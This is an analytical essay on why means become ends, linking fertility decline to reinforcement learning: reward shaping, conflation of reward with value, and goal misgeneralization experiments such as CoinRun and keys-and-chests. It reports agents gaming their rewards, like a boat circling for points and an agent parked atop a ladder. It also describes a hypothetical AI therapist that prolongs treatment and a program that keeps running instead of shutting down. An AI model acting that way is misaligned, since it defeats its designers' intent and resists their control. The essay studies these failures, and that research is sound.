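Many people have fewer children than they want. About one in five survey respondents expected not to have the number they wanted, and most of these expected to have too few. Among respondents over 50, 40% had not had the number they wanted. More than half named money worries, including housing and insecure work, as an obstacle. Others had no suitable partner or were in poor health.

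Part of this shortfall, like hunger, comes from a lack of means. But "we can't afford another child" can mean either that the family would go short of food or that the child would have to share a bedroom. In the second case, the parents have put their standard of living ahead of a child they say they want. That could be a mistaken priority or a reasonable choice by people who want both, and the survey doesn't distinguish between the two.

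Births have fallen almost everywhere. The United Nations puts world fertility at 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990, and more than half of all countries are below 2.1, roughly the level that keeps a population steady. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) argue in *Terra Incognita* that the world as a whole is now probably below replacement. They put fertility this year at no more than 2.19 and the replacement level at about 2.20, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. That difference is well within measurement error, so the decline itself is clearer than the date when fertility fell below replacement. Colombia had 1.01 births per woman in 2025, and at that rate each generation is about half the size of the one before.

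Low fertility has also proved hard to reverse. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) counts 55 countries and territories where fertility had fallen below 1.5 births per woman by 2006. In 40 of them, it later rose by at least 0.2 births per woman, partly because women had stopped putting off births, but in 32 of those 40 it has since dropped back below 1.5.

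The recent fall in birth rates only partly fits the view that paid work, which began as a means, has displaced children. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick find that the fall has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women, whom one would not expect to be absorbed in a career. None of the usual explanations, from housing costs to smartphones, seems large enough to account for the fall on its own. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick suggest that modern societies have made big families more expensive and childlessness easier, though they call this speculative.

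These figures are the basis for the view that people have departed from reproductive success, though the case doesn't depend on fertility being below 2.1. Most people in the UNFPA survey wanted two or more children, so the wish for children does seem real. But someone who valued descendants as such would want as many as could survive, and would see a chance to donate sperm or eggs as one of the best offers they ever got. Hardly anyone feels this way, and rich people, who could raise ten children in comfort, seldom try to.

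The opposing view is that people's wants haven't really separated from reproduction, because if they had, there would be far fewer people. The world population was 8.2 billion in 2024, and the UN expects it to be about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Few large animals have ever been so numerous.

This is a good argument about the past. For nearly all of human history, people who pursued food, safety, sex and company left enough descendants to populate the world without having to care about genes. The argument is weaker for what people pursue now, because a population can keep growing long after its members start having fewer children. The UN attributes 79% of the growth it expects up to 2054 to the young age structure created by earlier births, and longer lives also add to the total. If Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick are right, the population will peak in about 2056, at around nine billion.

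Natural selection may eventually close some of the gap. If the wish for a large family is partly inherited, it will become more common, because people who have it will leave more descendants. But Ainslie notes that such corrections take many generations, and reliable contraception has been widespread for only two or three. In the meantime, people act on their existing drives, which lead them to seek sex, company and, for most, a child or two.

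## Mathematical results on rewarding sub-goals

A simple learning program stores what it has learned as a table of numbers, so we can calculate how long a sub-goal keeps its value after its purpose has gone. We can't measure a miser's love of money this directly. How long the value lasts depends mainly on where the program stores it. Experience gradually corrects the value function, which is the program's estimate of future reward, but it doesn't correct a value that a designer has written into the reward function, because the program takes its rewards as given.

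### How a stored value wears off

Many programs learn with the **temporal-difference update**. After each step, the program adjusts the stored value of the state it has just left:

new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × value of next state − old value)

The learning rate α is the share of the error that the program corrects in each update, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The textbook section *Temporal Differences* explains that the program raises its prediction when the new value is higher and lowers it when the new value is lower.

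Say that a program has a stored value of 10 for a certain room, because it has always received a reward of 10 there, and that nothing of value comes afterwards. The designer then removes the reward. With α = 0.1, each visit takes off a tenth of what is left, so the value falls from 10 to 9 and then to 8.1. After 20 visits it is

10 × 0.9^20 ≈ 1.2.

The value stays at 10 if the program never goes back to the room or if the designer has switched learning off.

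A program that mostly chooses whatever it values highest will correct overestimates much sooner than underestimates. It goes to a room it overrates and gets less reward than it predicted, but it avoids a room it underrates and so learns nothing about it, unless it sometimes acts at random. An outdated fear should therefore last longer than an outdated attraction, as with the rats that keep running from a shock the experimenter has disconnected.

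The learning rate also affects how quickly a stored value falls once rewards stop. If a program stores a plain average of all the rewards it has received in a room, its learning rate shrinks with every visit. After 1,000 visits with a reward of 10, 20 visits with no reward lower the average only to 9.8, and halving it takes 1,000 unrewarded visits. A constant learning rate avoids this by giving recent visits more weight.

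The worth of a sub-goal also lasts longer the further it is from the end it serves. Take a program that repeatedly earns money and then buys a meal with a reward of 10. With γ = 0.9, the money has a stored value of 9. Now the meal becomes worthless. On the next pass, the program updates the money from the stored value of the meal, which is still 10, so the money keeps its 9. Only then does the program reach the meal and lower its value to 9. The money starts to lose value one pass later, and anything that leads to the money starts later still. With α = 0.1, this is what remains after 20 passes:

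| State | Value before | Value after 20 passes | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal | 10 | 1.2 | 12% |
| Money, one step before the meal | 9 | 3.5 | 39% |
| A state five steps before the meal | 5.9 | 5.8 | 99% |

After 100 passes, the state five steps before the meal has about 6% of its value left, so distance only delays the correction. Programs that plan with a model of their surroundings, or that use each shortfall to update several earlier states at once, correct the value sooner. If people learn at all like the simple program, they should be slow to revise how much they value things that are many steps from any drive, such as a professional qualification.

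The rule models animals imperfectly, though. Occasional reward makes learned behaviour last longer in animals, but under this rule it does not keep the stored value high. If the reward of 10 comes on only one visit in ten, the stored value falls until it fluctuates around 1.

Under this rule, a sub-goal can lag behind changes in its original drive for a long time, but it cannot become independent of that drive while the program keeps going through the whole chain and learning from it. For the attachment to last, something must keep rewarding the sub-goal itself.

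### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Designers often reward sub-goals because a program rewarded only at the goal may wander for a very long time before it first gets there. Until then, it has no reward to learn from. Adding rewards to guide the program is called **reward shaping**.

The obvious method is a bonus for each step in the right direction. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, shows how this goes wrong. A bicycle moves along a line of four positions towards a goal worth 100, and each move costs 1. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward and a move back now bring

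(−1 + 3) + (−1) = +1.

Each round trip earns the bicycle another point, so with no discounting and no time limit, making another trip is always better than finishing. In practice, a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles for much the same reason.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from *s* to *s′* is

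F = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

The bicycle's four positions might have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. Ignoring the discount, a move forward still earns 3, but a move back now loses 3. The round trip costs 2, exactly as it did before the designer added anything. The same is true of any loop, since every potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For a loop through states A, B and C,

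[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0.

With a discount, the extra rewards along a route of T steps add up to

γ^T × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state).

If the route never ends, γ^T approaches 0 as T grows. If it ends, the potential of the final state is defined as 0. In both cases, the total extra reward is −Φ(first state). Because this amount depends only on the first state, adding it doesn't change which route from that state is best.

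The same reasoning applies to single choices. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state *s* by Φ(*s*). If two actions were worth 7 and 5 and the state has a potential of 3, they are now worth 4 and 2. Klassen notes that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that was nearly the best therefore also remains nearly the best.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of extra reward, apart from rescaling the original rewards, may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. A bonus that the agent can collect only once is safer than a repeated one, but it can still do harm, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out. For example, an agent that gets 5 points for passing a milestone will take a detour that loses it 3 points to get there, even if the milestone is of no use on that trip.

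Potentials can also give credit for sub-goals. Klassen describes an experiment from the 1999 paper in which an agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Each flag raised the potential by a fifth of the estimated length of the trip, so on a 40-step trip each flag was worth 8. The agent's state included which flags it had collected, and returning to one of those flags earned it nothing more.

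Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that this kind of reward has the same effect as leaving the rewards alone and adding Φ to the program's initial stored values. The result holds for the usual learning rules, provided the program chooses actions by comparing their values, as nearly all programs do. The potential therefore gives the program an initial estimate of the sub-goal's value rather than a new end. If the estimate is wrong, experience gradually corrects it, as it did with the room whose reward had gone.

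Ng and colleagues' theorem is about which policy is best, not how quickly a program finds it. According to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), a bad potential can slow learning by any amount. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives an example in which an agent has to cross a grid without falling into lava. The potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled so that it starts at −1. Both the goal and the lava end the attempt, so both have a potential of 0. Halfway across, the potential is −0.5, and stepping into the lava earns an extra 0.5, while the best safe step earns only about 0.12. Over a whole attempt, the extra rewards come to the same discounted total of 1 whether the agent arrives or dies, so only the original reward gives it a reason to avoid the lava. Early in training, the agent could easily learn to step into the lava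 before it learns to avoid it.

The standard guarantee also assumes that the potential stays fixed, but in current systems the guidance often changes during training, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Some designers don't use potentials at all. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a language model wrote extra rewards that lacked the required form and so carried no guarantee.

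### Treating a means as an end

Without a potential, a sub-goal reward can do a great deal of damage, as Marklund and colleagues show in their work on conflation. By their definition, a proxy reward conflates reward and value to degree β if

*c* × proxy reward + *k* = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value,

where β is more than 0 and at most 1. The constants *c* (which must be positive) and *k* only stretch or shift the scale, which makes no difference to what an agent prefers. "Value" here means how much better than average the future looks from a state, for an agent that acts in the best way. When β is 1, the designer has used the value function as the reward function.

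Their example has three states:

- **A common state**, with a reward of 0. An agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- **A sub-goal**, with a reward of −1. The agent can stay here or move on to the goal.
- **A goal**, with a large reward M. From here the agent always returns to the common state.

Take M = 20 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always tries to move on spends 100 steps on average in the common state, then one at the sub-goal and one at the goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 in about 102 steps, which gives

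19 ÷ 102 ≈ 0.186 per step.

This is the best it can do. The worst is to stay at the sub-goal for ever, which gives −1 per step.

Now suppose that the proxy reward is correct except at the sub-goal, where it is *x* instead of −1. Judged by the proxy, staying at the sub-goal earns *x* per step and moving on earns (*x* + 20) ÷ 102. Staying is better when

*x* > 20 ÷ 101 ≈ 0.198.

A proxy reward of 0.2 at the sub-goal, a hundredth of the reward at the goal, is enough to keep the agent at the sub-goal. The agent then maximizes its proxy reward, but its true reward averages −1, the worst possible result.

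The size of the error needed to trap the agent at the sub-goal depends heavily on ε. Marklund and colleagues use a proxy reward of M/20 at the sub-goal, which is 1 when M is 20. At ε = 0.01, that is more than enough to trap the agent. But their diagram uses ε = 1/15, which makes the goal easier to get back to. Moving on then earns (1 + 20) ÷ 17 ≈ 1.24 by the proxy, which beats 1, so the agent behaves well. The proxy reward would have to exceed 1.25 to trap it. A proxy reward of M/20 traps the agent only if ε is below 1/19. Marklund and colleagues do say that ε must be small, so this is not an error in their argument, but the conflation is "slight" only relative to a goal that is both very good and very hard to revisit.

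We can also work out what each degree of conflation does. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, and taking the common state as 0, the sub-goal has a value of about 18.6 and the goal about 19.8. Mixing these with the true rewards gives:

| Degree of conflation (β) | Proxy reward at sub-goal | Proxy reward at goal | What the agent does | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | Moves on | 0.186 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | 19.99 | Moves on | 0.186 |
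| 0.07 | 0.37 | 19.99 | Stays at the sub-goal | −1 |
| 1 | 18.6 | 19.8 | Stays at the sub-goal | −1 |

The change comes at a β of about 0.061. Below that value, conflation does no harm, and just above it the agent does as badly as possible. At ε = 1/15, the change comes at a β of about 0.126.

Theorem 1 generalizes this result for the three-state example. For any degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every agent that is optimal under the proxy will average −1 under the true reward. The proof requires M to be more than 9/β², or about 1,800 when β is 0.07, though the table shows that a much smaller M can be enough. But in the theorem, the environment is chosen after the degree of conflation. In a given environment of this kind, a small enough degree of conflation is harmless, so a designer who knows roughly how often the agent can reach the goal has some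 idea of how careful to be.

The sub-goal's high value of 18.6 is justified, because the goal is one step away. If the agent keeps this number in its value function, it compares 18.6 with the goal's 19.8 and moves on to the goal. If the designer uses the number as a potential, the agent gains 18.6 on reaching the sub-goal and another 1.2 at the goal, loses 19.8 on returning to the common state, and gains nothing extra by staying put. The agent can collect 18.6 again at every step only if the number is a reward for being in the sub-goal state. Disappointment cannot correct this, because the agent never receives less proxy reward than it expects.

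### How a learned reward function comes to contain means

Designers of AI systems often learn the reward function from people instead of writing it themselves. They show someone two short clips of an agent's behaviour, ask which is better, and look for a reward function that would explain the answers. The usual method assumes that people compare only the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues point out that people also consider where each clip ends. If a clip ends with the agent one step from the goal, a person will probably prefer it, even though the agent has not yet earned any reward.

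Suppose a person values state A 2 points more than state B, only because of what A leads to. In the model, she will choose the clip that ends in A about 88% of the time. The learning method finds the difference in reward that would produce the same 88%. This difference is also 2, so the method measures her preference correctly but wrongly treats A as good in itself.

Theorem 2 extends this to a whole environment. The learned reward function equals the value function, up to a constant, if each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the comparisons link all the states together, and there is unlimited data. Conflation is then complete (β = 1), even though the person's choices follow the model exactly and the method makes no measurement errors.

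Theorem 3 applies this result to the three-state example. If the person judges the future correctly, an agent that maximizes the learned reward will average −1. At ε = 0.01, this is true for any M above about 1.01, so the goal no longer has to be much better than everything else. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect the outcome to be just as bad, but Theorem 2 covers only single steps.

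Confusing reward with foresight can be harmless. Some people may judge an action by its advantage, meaning how much worse it is than the best action available. Marklund and colleagues report that Knox and others found in 2024 that using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. In the three-state example, the advantage is about −1.19 for staying at the sub-goal and 0 for moving on, so the agent moves on. But when Knox's group trained agents on learned rewards that only approximated the advantage, the agents did poorly.

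### Where conflation is dangerous

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties of an environment that make conflation dangerous:

1. Some states offer high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
2. Some states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their own reward is well below average.

They illustrate this with an imagined AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. A human therapist might first ask a patient to resist washing his hands for a minute, then for longer periods. If the program learns its rewards from transcripts of good therapy, it will probably come to treat each short success as good in itself. It gets no more reward once a cured patient leaves, so it does best by asking for one-minute efforts indefinitely. They also suggest that a program whose designer wants it to shut down might be rewarded for steps towards shutting down,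 and so keep running in order to repeat those steps.

Both cases are hypothetical. Theorem 1 applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem for later work. They think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems, where the learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value. They also expect that a provider would notice and fix the therapist's behaviour, though the program might then settle on a different sub-goal that needed another fix.

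The same two properties may help explain why people who value money for itself still eat. If ε is 0.5 instead of 0.01, so that the goal is easy to get back to, a proxy reward at the sub-goal traps the agent only if it is above about 6.7, a third of the reward at the goal. Hunger is more like this case, because a person can eat several times a day and a meal becomes more rewarding the longer she goes without one. An evening with an old friend may take weeks to arrange, while there is always more work to do. On this reasoning, a want that began as a means should displace company more easily than food. This is speculative, since the model was not designed to describe people, and people don't search for the best policy as thoroughly as the theorems assume.

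### When good parts make a bad whole

A program can also learn the wrong priorities when all its rewards are correct. Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000) describes a method in which a programmer divides a task into sub-tasks and the program learns each one separately. This saves a lot of learning, because a program that has learned to cross a room can use the skill on many errands. But the best way to do a sub-task may depend on the errand.

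His example is a robot that has to get from the left of two rooms to a spot in the right one, at a cost of 1 per move. There are two doors. From just beyond the upper door, the goal is 2 moves away, and from just beyond the lower door it is 6. The first sub-task is to leave the left room, and the robot learns to do this as quickly as possible. Suppose it starts 2 moves from the lower door and 4 from the upper one:

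lower door: 2 + 6 = 8 moves

upper door: 4 + 2 = 6 moves

The robot takes the lower door because that is the quickest way out of the room, but its whole journey is 2 moves longer than necessary.

Dietterich calls a policy **recursively optimal** if the policy for each sub-task is the best by that sub-task's own standard, given the policies for the smaller sub-tasks within it. A **hierarchically optimal** policy earns the most total reward that the programmer's division of the task allows. The robot's route is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal. Even a hierarchically optimal policy may fall short of the best possible one, because the division can rule out good routes.

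The mistake disappears if the sub-task's reward for leaving by each door is the value of the state just beyond it. Those values are −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower door, so the robot compares −4 − 2 = −6 with −2 − 6 = −8 and takes the upper door.

Finding those numbers can be slow, though. A program can guess them, solve the whole problem, correct the guesses and start again, but Dietterich notes that this isn't always faster than solving the original problem without sub-tasks. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes another option, which is to include relevant facts about the wider situation, such as the robot's destination, in the sub-task. The program can then choose the best exit for each trip, but it has more to learn. Dietterich chose to accept the weaker kind of optimality because sub-tasks that don't depend on their context are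 easier to learn and reuse.

A badly defined sub-task can cause much worse problems than a detour. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the programmer defines the right-hand sub-task, by analogy with the left-hand one, as finished when the robot either leaves the room or reaches the goal. From most positions in the right room, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back through the door to complete the sub-task, starts again in the left room, and repeats this loop forever. Dietterich's group found such mistakes easy to make.

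Each of these sub-goals still serves its purpose, and the robot still needs to leave the left room. The error is like that of a shopper who spends more on petrol driving across town than they save on bread. An agent can therefore have the wrong priorities, by the standard of its own overall reward, without having any detached sub-goals.

### Why a limited agent may need sub-goal rewards

Agents with limited time or foresight can do better when the designer gives some reward for the means as well as for the final goal. All these results might suggest rewarding only the final goal, which would suit an agent with unlimited time and foresight.

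If a program can plan only two steps ahead and is four steps from a meal, it finds no reward in any direction, so it has no basis for choosing which way to go. If the designer puts a small reward halfway, the program goes there, and the meal is then within its planning range. A suitable potential function would also work, if the designer knew the environment well enough to write one.

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) studied this problem from an evolutionary perspective. They distinguished between the reward function, which an agent learns from, and the fitness function, which measures how well its life went. The best reward function for a given kind of agent gives those agents the highest average fitness across the environments they might be born into, and it need not resemble the fitness function.

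In the first experiment, a simulated agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with internal walls. Food was in one corner and water in another, and their positions varied between lives. The agent gained fitness only by eating, but it could not eat while thirsty. After a drink, it had a one-in-ten chance at each step of becoming thirsty again.

Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. These are the rewards in the best one:

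| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row mattered most. In that row, the reward was 0.04 lower when the agent was thirsty, although thirst had no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on fitness alone also penalised thirst in this way. With enough time, an agent rewarded only for eating would have learned that it needed to drink first. The penalty apparently helped because the agent learned this faster.

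Fitness was highest with a penalty of about 0.04 and fell with larger or smaller penalties. Some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agents stayed well hydrated but did not eat often enough. Judged by fitness, those agents had the wrong priorities, much like the agent that stays at the sub-goal.

A second experiment gave the agents two boxes that could contain food. To eat, an agent had to open a closed box and take the food on the very next step, before it escaped. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made opening boxes slightly rewarding in itself. Agents with this reward function spent those 10,000 steps opening boxes for no benefit, and could use the food as soon as it appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning at that point.

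Singh and colleagues suggest that evolution made play and exploration enjoyable for a similar reason. They propose that this enjoyment is innate rather than learned by associating play with food. If so, the reward function that evolved in animals directly rewards sub-goals of reproductive success.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-chosen internal rewards can help a limited agent serve its designer's goals. Bratman, Singh and colleagues make the same case in *Strong Mitigation*, describing earlier results in which a suitable reward function partly makes up for an agent's limited computing power.

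These benefits depend on matching the reward function to the agent and its surroundings. Singh and colleagues found theirs by testing thousands of candidates in the kind of environment where the agents would live, which few designers can do for a system that will work in the outside world. The penalty for thirst was useful because thirst always prevented eating. If the agents could later eat while thirsty, they might still keep leaving the food to walk to the water, because experience could teach them new routes but could not remove the penalty.

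## Experiments with artificial agents

In some experiments, artificial agents pursued a sub-goal because the designer rewarded the sub-goal itself. In others, the designer rewarded only the final goal, and the agent learned to pursue the sub-goal anyway. The second kind is the better comparison for Allport's miser, because no one rewards a miser for hoarding.

### When the designer rewards the sub-goal

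In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to steer a simulated bicycle. According to Marklund and colleagues, the agent earned reward for moving closer to its target rather than for reaching it. It learned to circle the target at varying distances and never arrived. That same year, in the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto warned against rewarding sub-goals.

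Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described a similar case in 2016. They wanted a boat in a racing game to complete laps as quickly as possible, and the boat earned reward for hitting targets along the course. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, without completing the lap.

Designers can also reward a sub-goal unintentionally. In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using reward functions that a program had learned. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. The learned reward function gave reward for being at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. It could keep collecting that reward, whereas completing the level ended the game. The three-state example in the previous section has the same structure.

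In another of these games, *Private Eye*, the player has to jump up to a window to catch a suspect. The agent kept moving left and right below the window, and when it jumped, it sometimes missed. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to reward almost catching the suspect. They treat this as a separate fault, which seems right, because a near miss resembles success but isn't a step towards it.

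Human trainers can cause the same problem. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ho and others in which treating people's feedback as reward could keep an agent in places with nothing of value.

All these agents did well by the rewards they were given, so their behaviour was a mistake only in light of what the designer intended. They are like a salesman paid per phone call who makes hundreds of calls and sells nothing. The Brelands' raccoon, rubbing its coins together, looks much like the circling boat, but the rubbing lost the raccoon food.

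### When the reward is right

**Goal misgeneralization** occurs when an agent trained on a correct reward competently pursues a different goal in new conditions. The definition requires competence to distinguish pursuit of the wrong goal from a lack of skill, as when an agent just bumps into walls in a new maze.

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported what they believe are the first demonstrations of this in trained agents. They used simple video games in which a program generates the levels, and usually trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. With so many levels, an agent could not do well by memorizing a few routes.

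In the game CoinRun, the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is always at the far right of the level. When Koch and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In a maze game, an agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. Another agent learned to find a yellow gem, and then consistently chose a yellow star over a red gem.

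These agents learned to pursue something that had accompanied the reward, much as people come to love money in Mill's account. Unlike money, though, the right-hand end of the level and the corner of the maze are not a means to anything, and the reward just happened to be there.

Koch and colleagues say that an agent has a goal if describing it that way helps to predict what it does. In a later version of the paper, they tested a formal measure of this on simple grids. The measure compares two explanations of a path: that an agent was heading for a particular square, or that it was responding in a fixed way to whatever was in front of it. The measure assigned the goal-seeking explanation a probability of 0.9999 for paths that led to where the goal used to be, and about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random. The researchers had generated these paths by rule, so the test shows that the measure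 can distinguish the two kinds of path, but not which explanation fits the CoinRun agent.

### Keys and chests

The keys-and-chests experiment, also by Koch and colleagues, comes closest to the claim about people. The agent moves around a maze containing keys and locked chests. It picks up a key by walking over it. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, it opens the chest and uses up the key. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens but none for picking up keys.

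The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. The number of chests an agent can open is the smaller of the two numbers, so in a training maze with 5 keys and 10 chests,

most chests it can open = min(5, 10) = 5.

With five keys and ten chests in the maze, another key would let the agent open another chest, but adding a chest would make no difference. Because chests were all over the maze, an agent that went from key to key would often pass one on the way, so it did well without doing much to seek out chests.

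Koch and colleagues then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. With 10 keys and 5 chests,

most chests it can open = min(10, 5) = 5,

and now an eleventh key would be useless, as would half of the ten already there. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys anyway before it opened the last of the chests. In this example, that would mean five surplus keys. Koch and colleagues don't report the average number of surplus keys, which makes it hard to say how strong the tendency was, but they describe the behaviour as routine.

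The corner of the screen displays the keys that the agent is already carrying. Occasionally, the agent spent the rest of the game trying to collect those keys and left chests unopened.

Collecting surplus keys cost the agent something by its own reward, because its training used a discount factor of 0.999 per step. If the agent made a 100-step detour for useless keys before opening a chest, the reward for that chest was worth

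0.999^100 ≈ 0.90

of what it would have been, a loss of about 10%. The agent that chased the display lost the remaining chests altogether.

A learned routine could also explain most of this behaviour. The agent may have learned to collect every key before opening the chests, which worked well enough in training, without being especially attracted to keys. It left chests unopened to go after pictures of keys in the display, which is slight evidence against this explanation, but it may have been unable to tell those pictures from keys in the maze.

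Even so, the experiment matches the claim about people in several ways that CoinRun does not. A key is a means to an end, because no chest opens without one. Keys were worth collecting when they were scarce, as money was when Ruth was poor, and the agent kept collecting them when it had plenty. It also kept opening chests, as the miser still eats. The agent learned to collect keys even though it was never rewarded for them.

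The match is weaker in one respect, because a devaluation test makes the end itself worthless, whereas here the chests kept their value and only the extra keys lost their use. The experiment is more like giving Ruth a large inheritance than giving her free meals for life.

### Could the agent have learned better?

The agent collected surplus keys, so its sub-goal doesn't seem to have been tied. A tied sub-goal would have required the agent to work out how many keys the chests needed, and nothing suggests that it did. But Koch and colleagues had stopped the agent's learning before the test, so it could not have corrected itself however many useless keys it collected. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the sub-goal was lagging or detached.

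The obvious test would be to switch learning back on in the key-rich mazes and see whether the agent stops collecting surplus keys. It probably would, since each detour slightly reduces its reward. If so, the keys were a lagging sub-goal. But if designers switch off an agent's learning after training, a lagging sub-goal lasts for as long as they use the agent.

It is also unclear which part of the agent needed correcting. The programs in the previous section choose actions by comparing stored values, but these agents have a separate policy that picks the actions, and training uses the value function to improve it. Koch and colleagues examined both in the CoinRun agent. Across 950 images from the game, the value function gave its highest estimates at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The estimated value peaked just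 before the agent reached the wall, so an agent guided by those estimates should have stopped there or come back. The CoinRun agent instead kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got that far.

So the policy was not steering the agent toward what the value function rated most highly, and seems instead to have learned something more like a tendency to move right. There was the same doubt about the heavily trained rats. Koch and colleagues checked this only in CoinRun, so it is unknown whether the other agent's value function rated surplus keys highly.

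Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it could find out where to go by following an expert that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the new guide even though it could observe that it was getting negative reward.

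This behaviour looks more like a detached sub-goal, because the agent could see evidence of failure throughout. But seeing a bad result only helps an agent that can change its behaviour in response. This agent had trained with a reliable guide, so it had little occasion to learn when to stop following it.

Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in Gopher, a language model. They showed it ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3, each with two unknowns whose values it had to ask for. It then correctly evaluated expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, it still asked at least one question before answering, such as "What's 6?". Every example had required questions to reach the answer, so the examples didn't show whether Gopher should ask only when a value was missing or ask every time.

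### How much variety prevents it

Agents learn the wrong goal much less often if training includes some situations where that goal earns them less. Koch and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin in a random place 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the time, and the more often the coin was placed randomly, the less often the agents ignored it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the paper on which the account by Shah and colleagues is based, reports that an agent trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level did well with coins anywhere in it.

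Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how much variety in training is enough. In their version of keys and chests, ordinary mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, while key-rich mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. With standard training, agents kept overvaluing keys until about 10% of the training mazes were key-rich. The threshold was about the same for a mouse that had to learn to look for cheese instead of going to a corner, but only about 1% when the misleading goal was a dish that the cheese usually sat on.

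Agents needed about as much correction for pursuing keys as for going to the corner. If they were especially prone to turn real means into ends, they should have needed more for the keys, since the corner is not a means to cheese. The comparison is rough because the games differ, but it suggests that agents learned both behaviors because each had nearly always coincided with reward.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also explain why a few informative mazes may not be enough. Suppose that the rewards run from 0 to 1 and that 1% of training mazes are rich in keys. An agent that earned nothing at all in those mazes would lose at most

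0.01 × 1 = 0.01

on average. Training rarely finds the very best policy, so it can easily stop at one that falls short by this much. If 10% of the mazes are rich in keys, the same agent could lose up to 0.1 on average, which gives training a much better reason to correct it. An agent that merely makes detours for useless keys loses less than this, so it needs more such mazes before the loss becomes noticeable.

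As a remedy, they tested choosing training mazes by **regret**, the difference between the best reward possible in a maze and the reward the agent gets. Suppose an agent spends so long collecting keys that it opens only one of three chests before time runs out. Its regret is 3 − 1 = 2, and the training program picks that maze more often. In an ordinary maze where the agent opens all the chests it has keys for, its regret is 0.

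The method often prevented misgeneralization where standard training did not. When 1% of the mazes supplied were key-rich or otherwise informative, every version of the method worked in the cheese-and-corner game. When given the true maximum reward for each maze, the most flexible version worked in all three games at every percentage tested above zero, down to 0.001%.

But the method also failed most clearly with keys and chests. A designer usually doesn't know the best possible reward, so a practical version of the method uses the highest reward the agent has earned in that maze. If the agent has never opened more than one chest there, its estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, as if it had nothing left to learn, even if the wrong goal has kept it from doing better. With this estimate, one version did worse than standard training.

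None of these experiments tries to remove the habit from an agent that has already formed it. The agents that learned the right goal had encountered key-rich mazes during their original training, and correcting the habit later may be harder. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes work by Nikishin and colleagues in which agents that relied too heavily on their earliest experience learned the rest of their task worse than identical agents trained normally. An agent like that could keep an outdated sub-goal for a long time because it learns poorly, and observers could easily mistake this for an attachment to the sub-goal.

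### Language models with a temporary goal

It is harder to tell which goals a language model has learned as a means to something else, because its training text already describes people who pursue money, points and power. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish changes to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, from the effects of text in the current conversation, which disappear when a new conversation begins.

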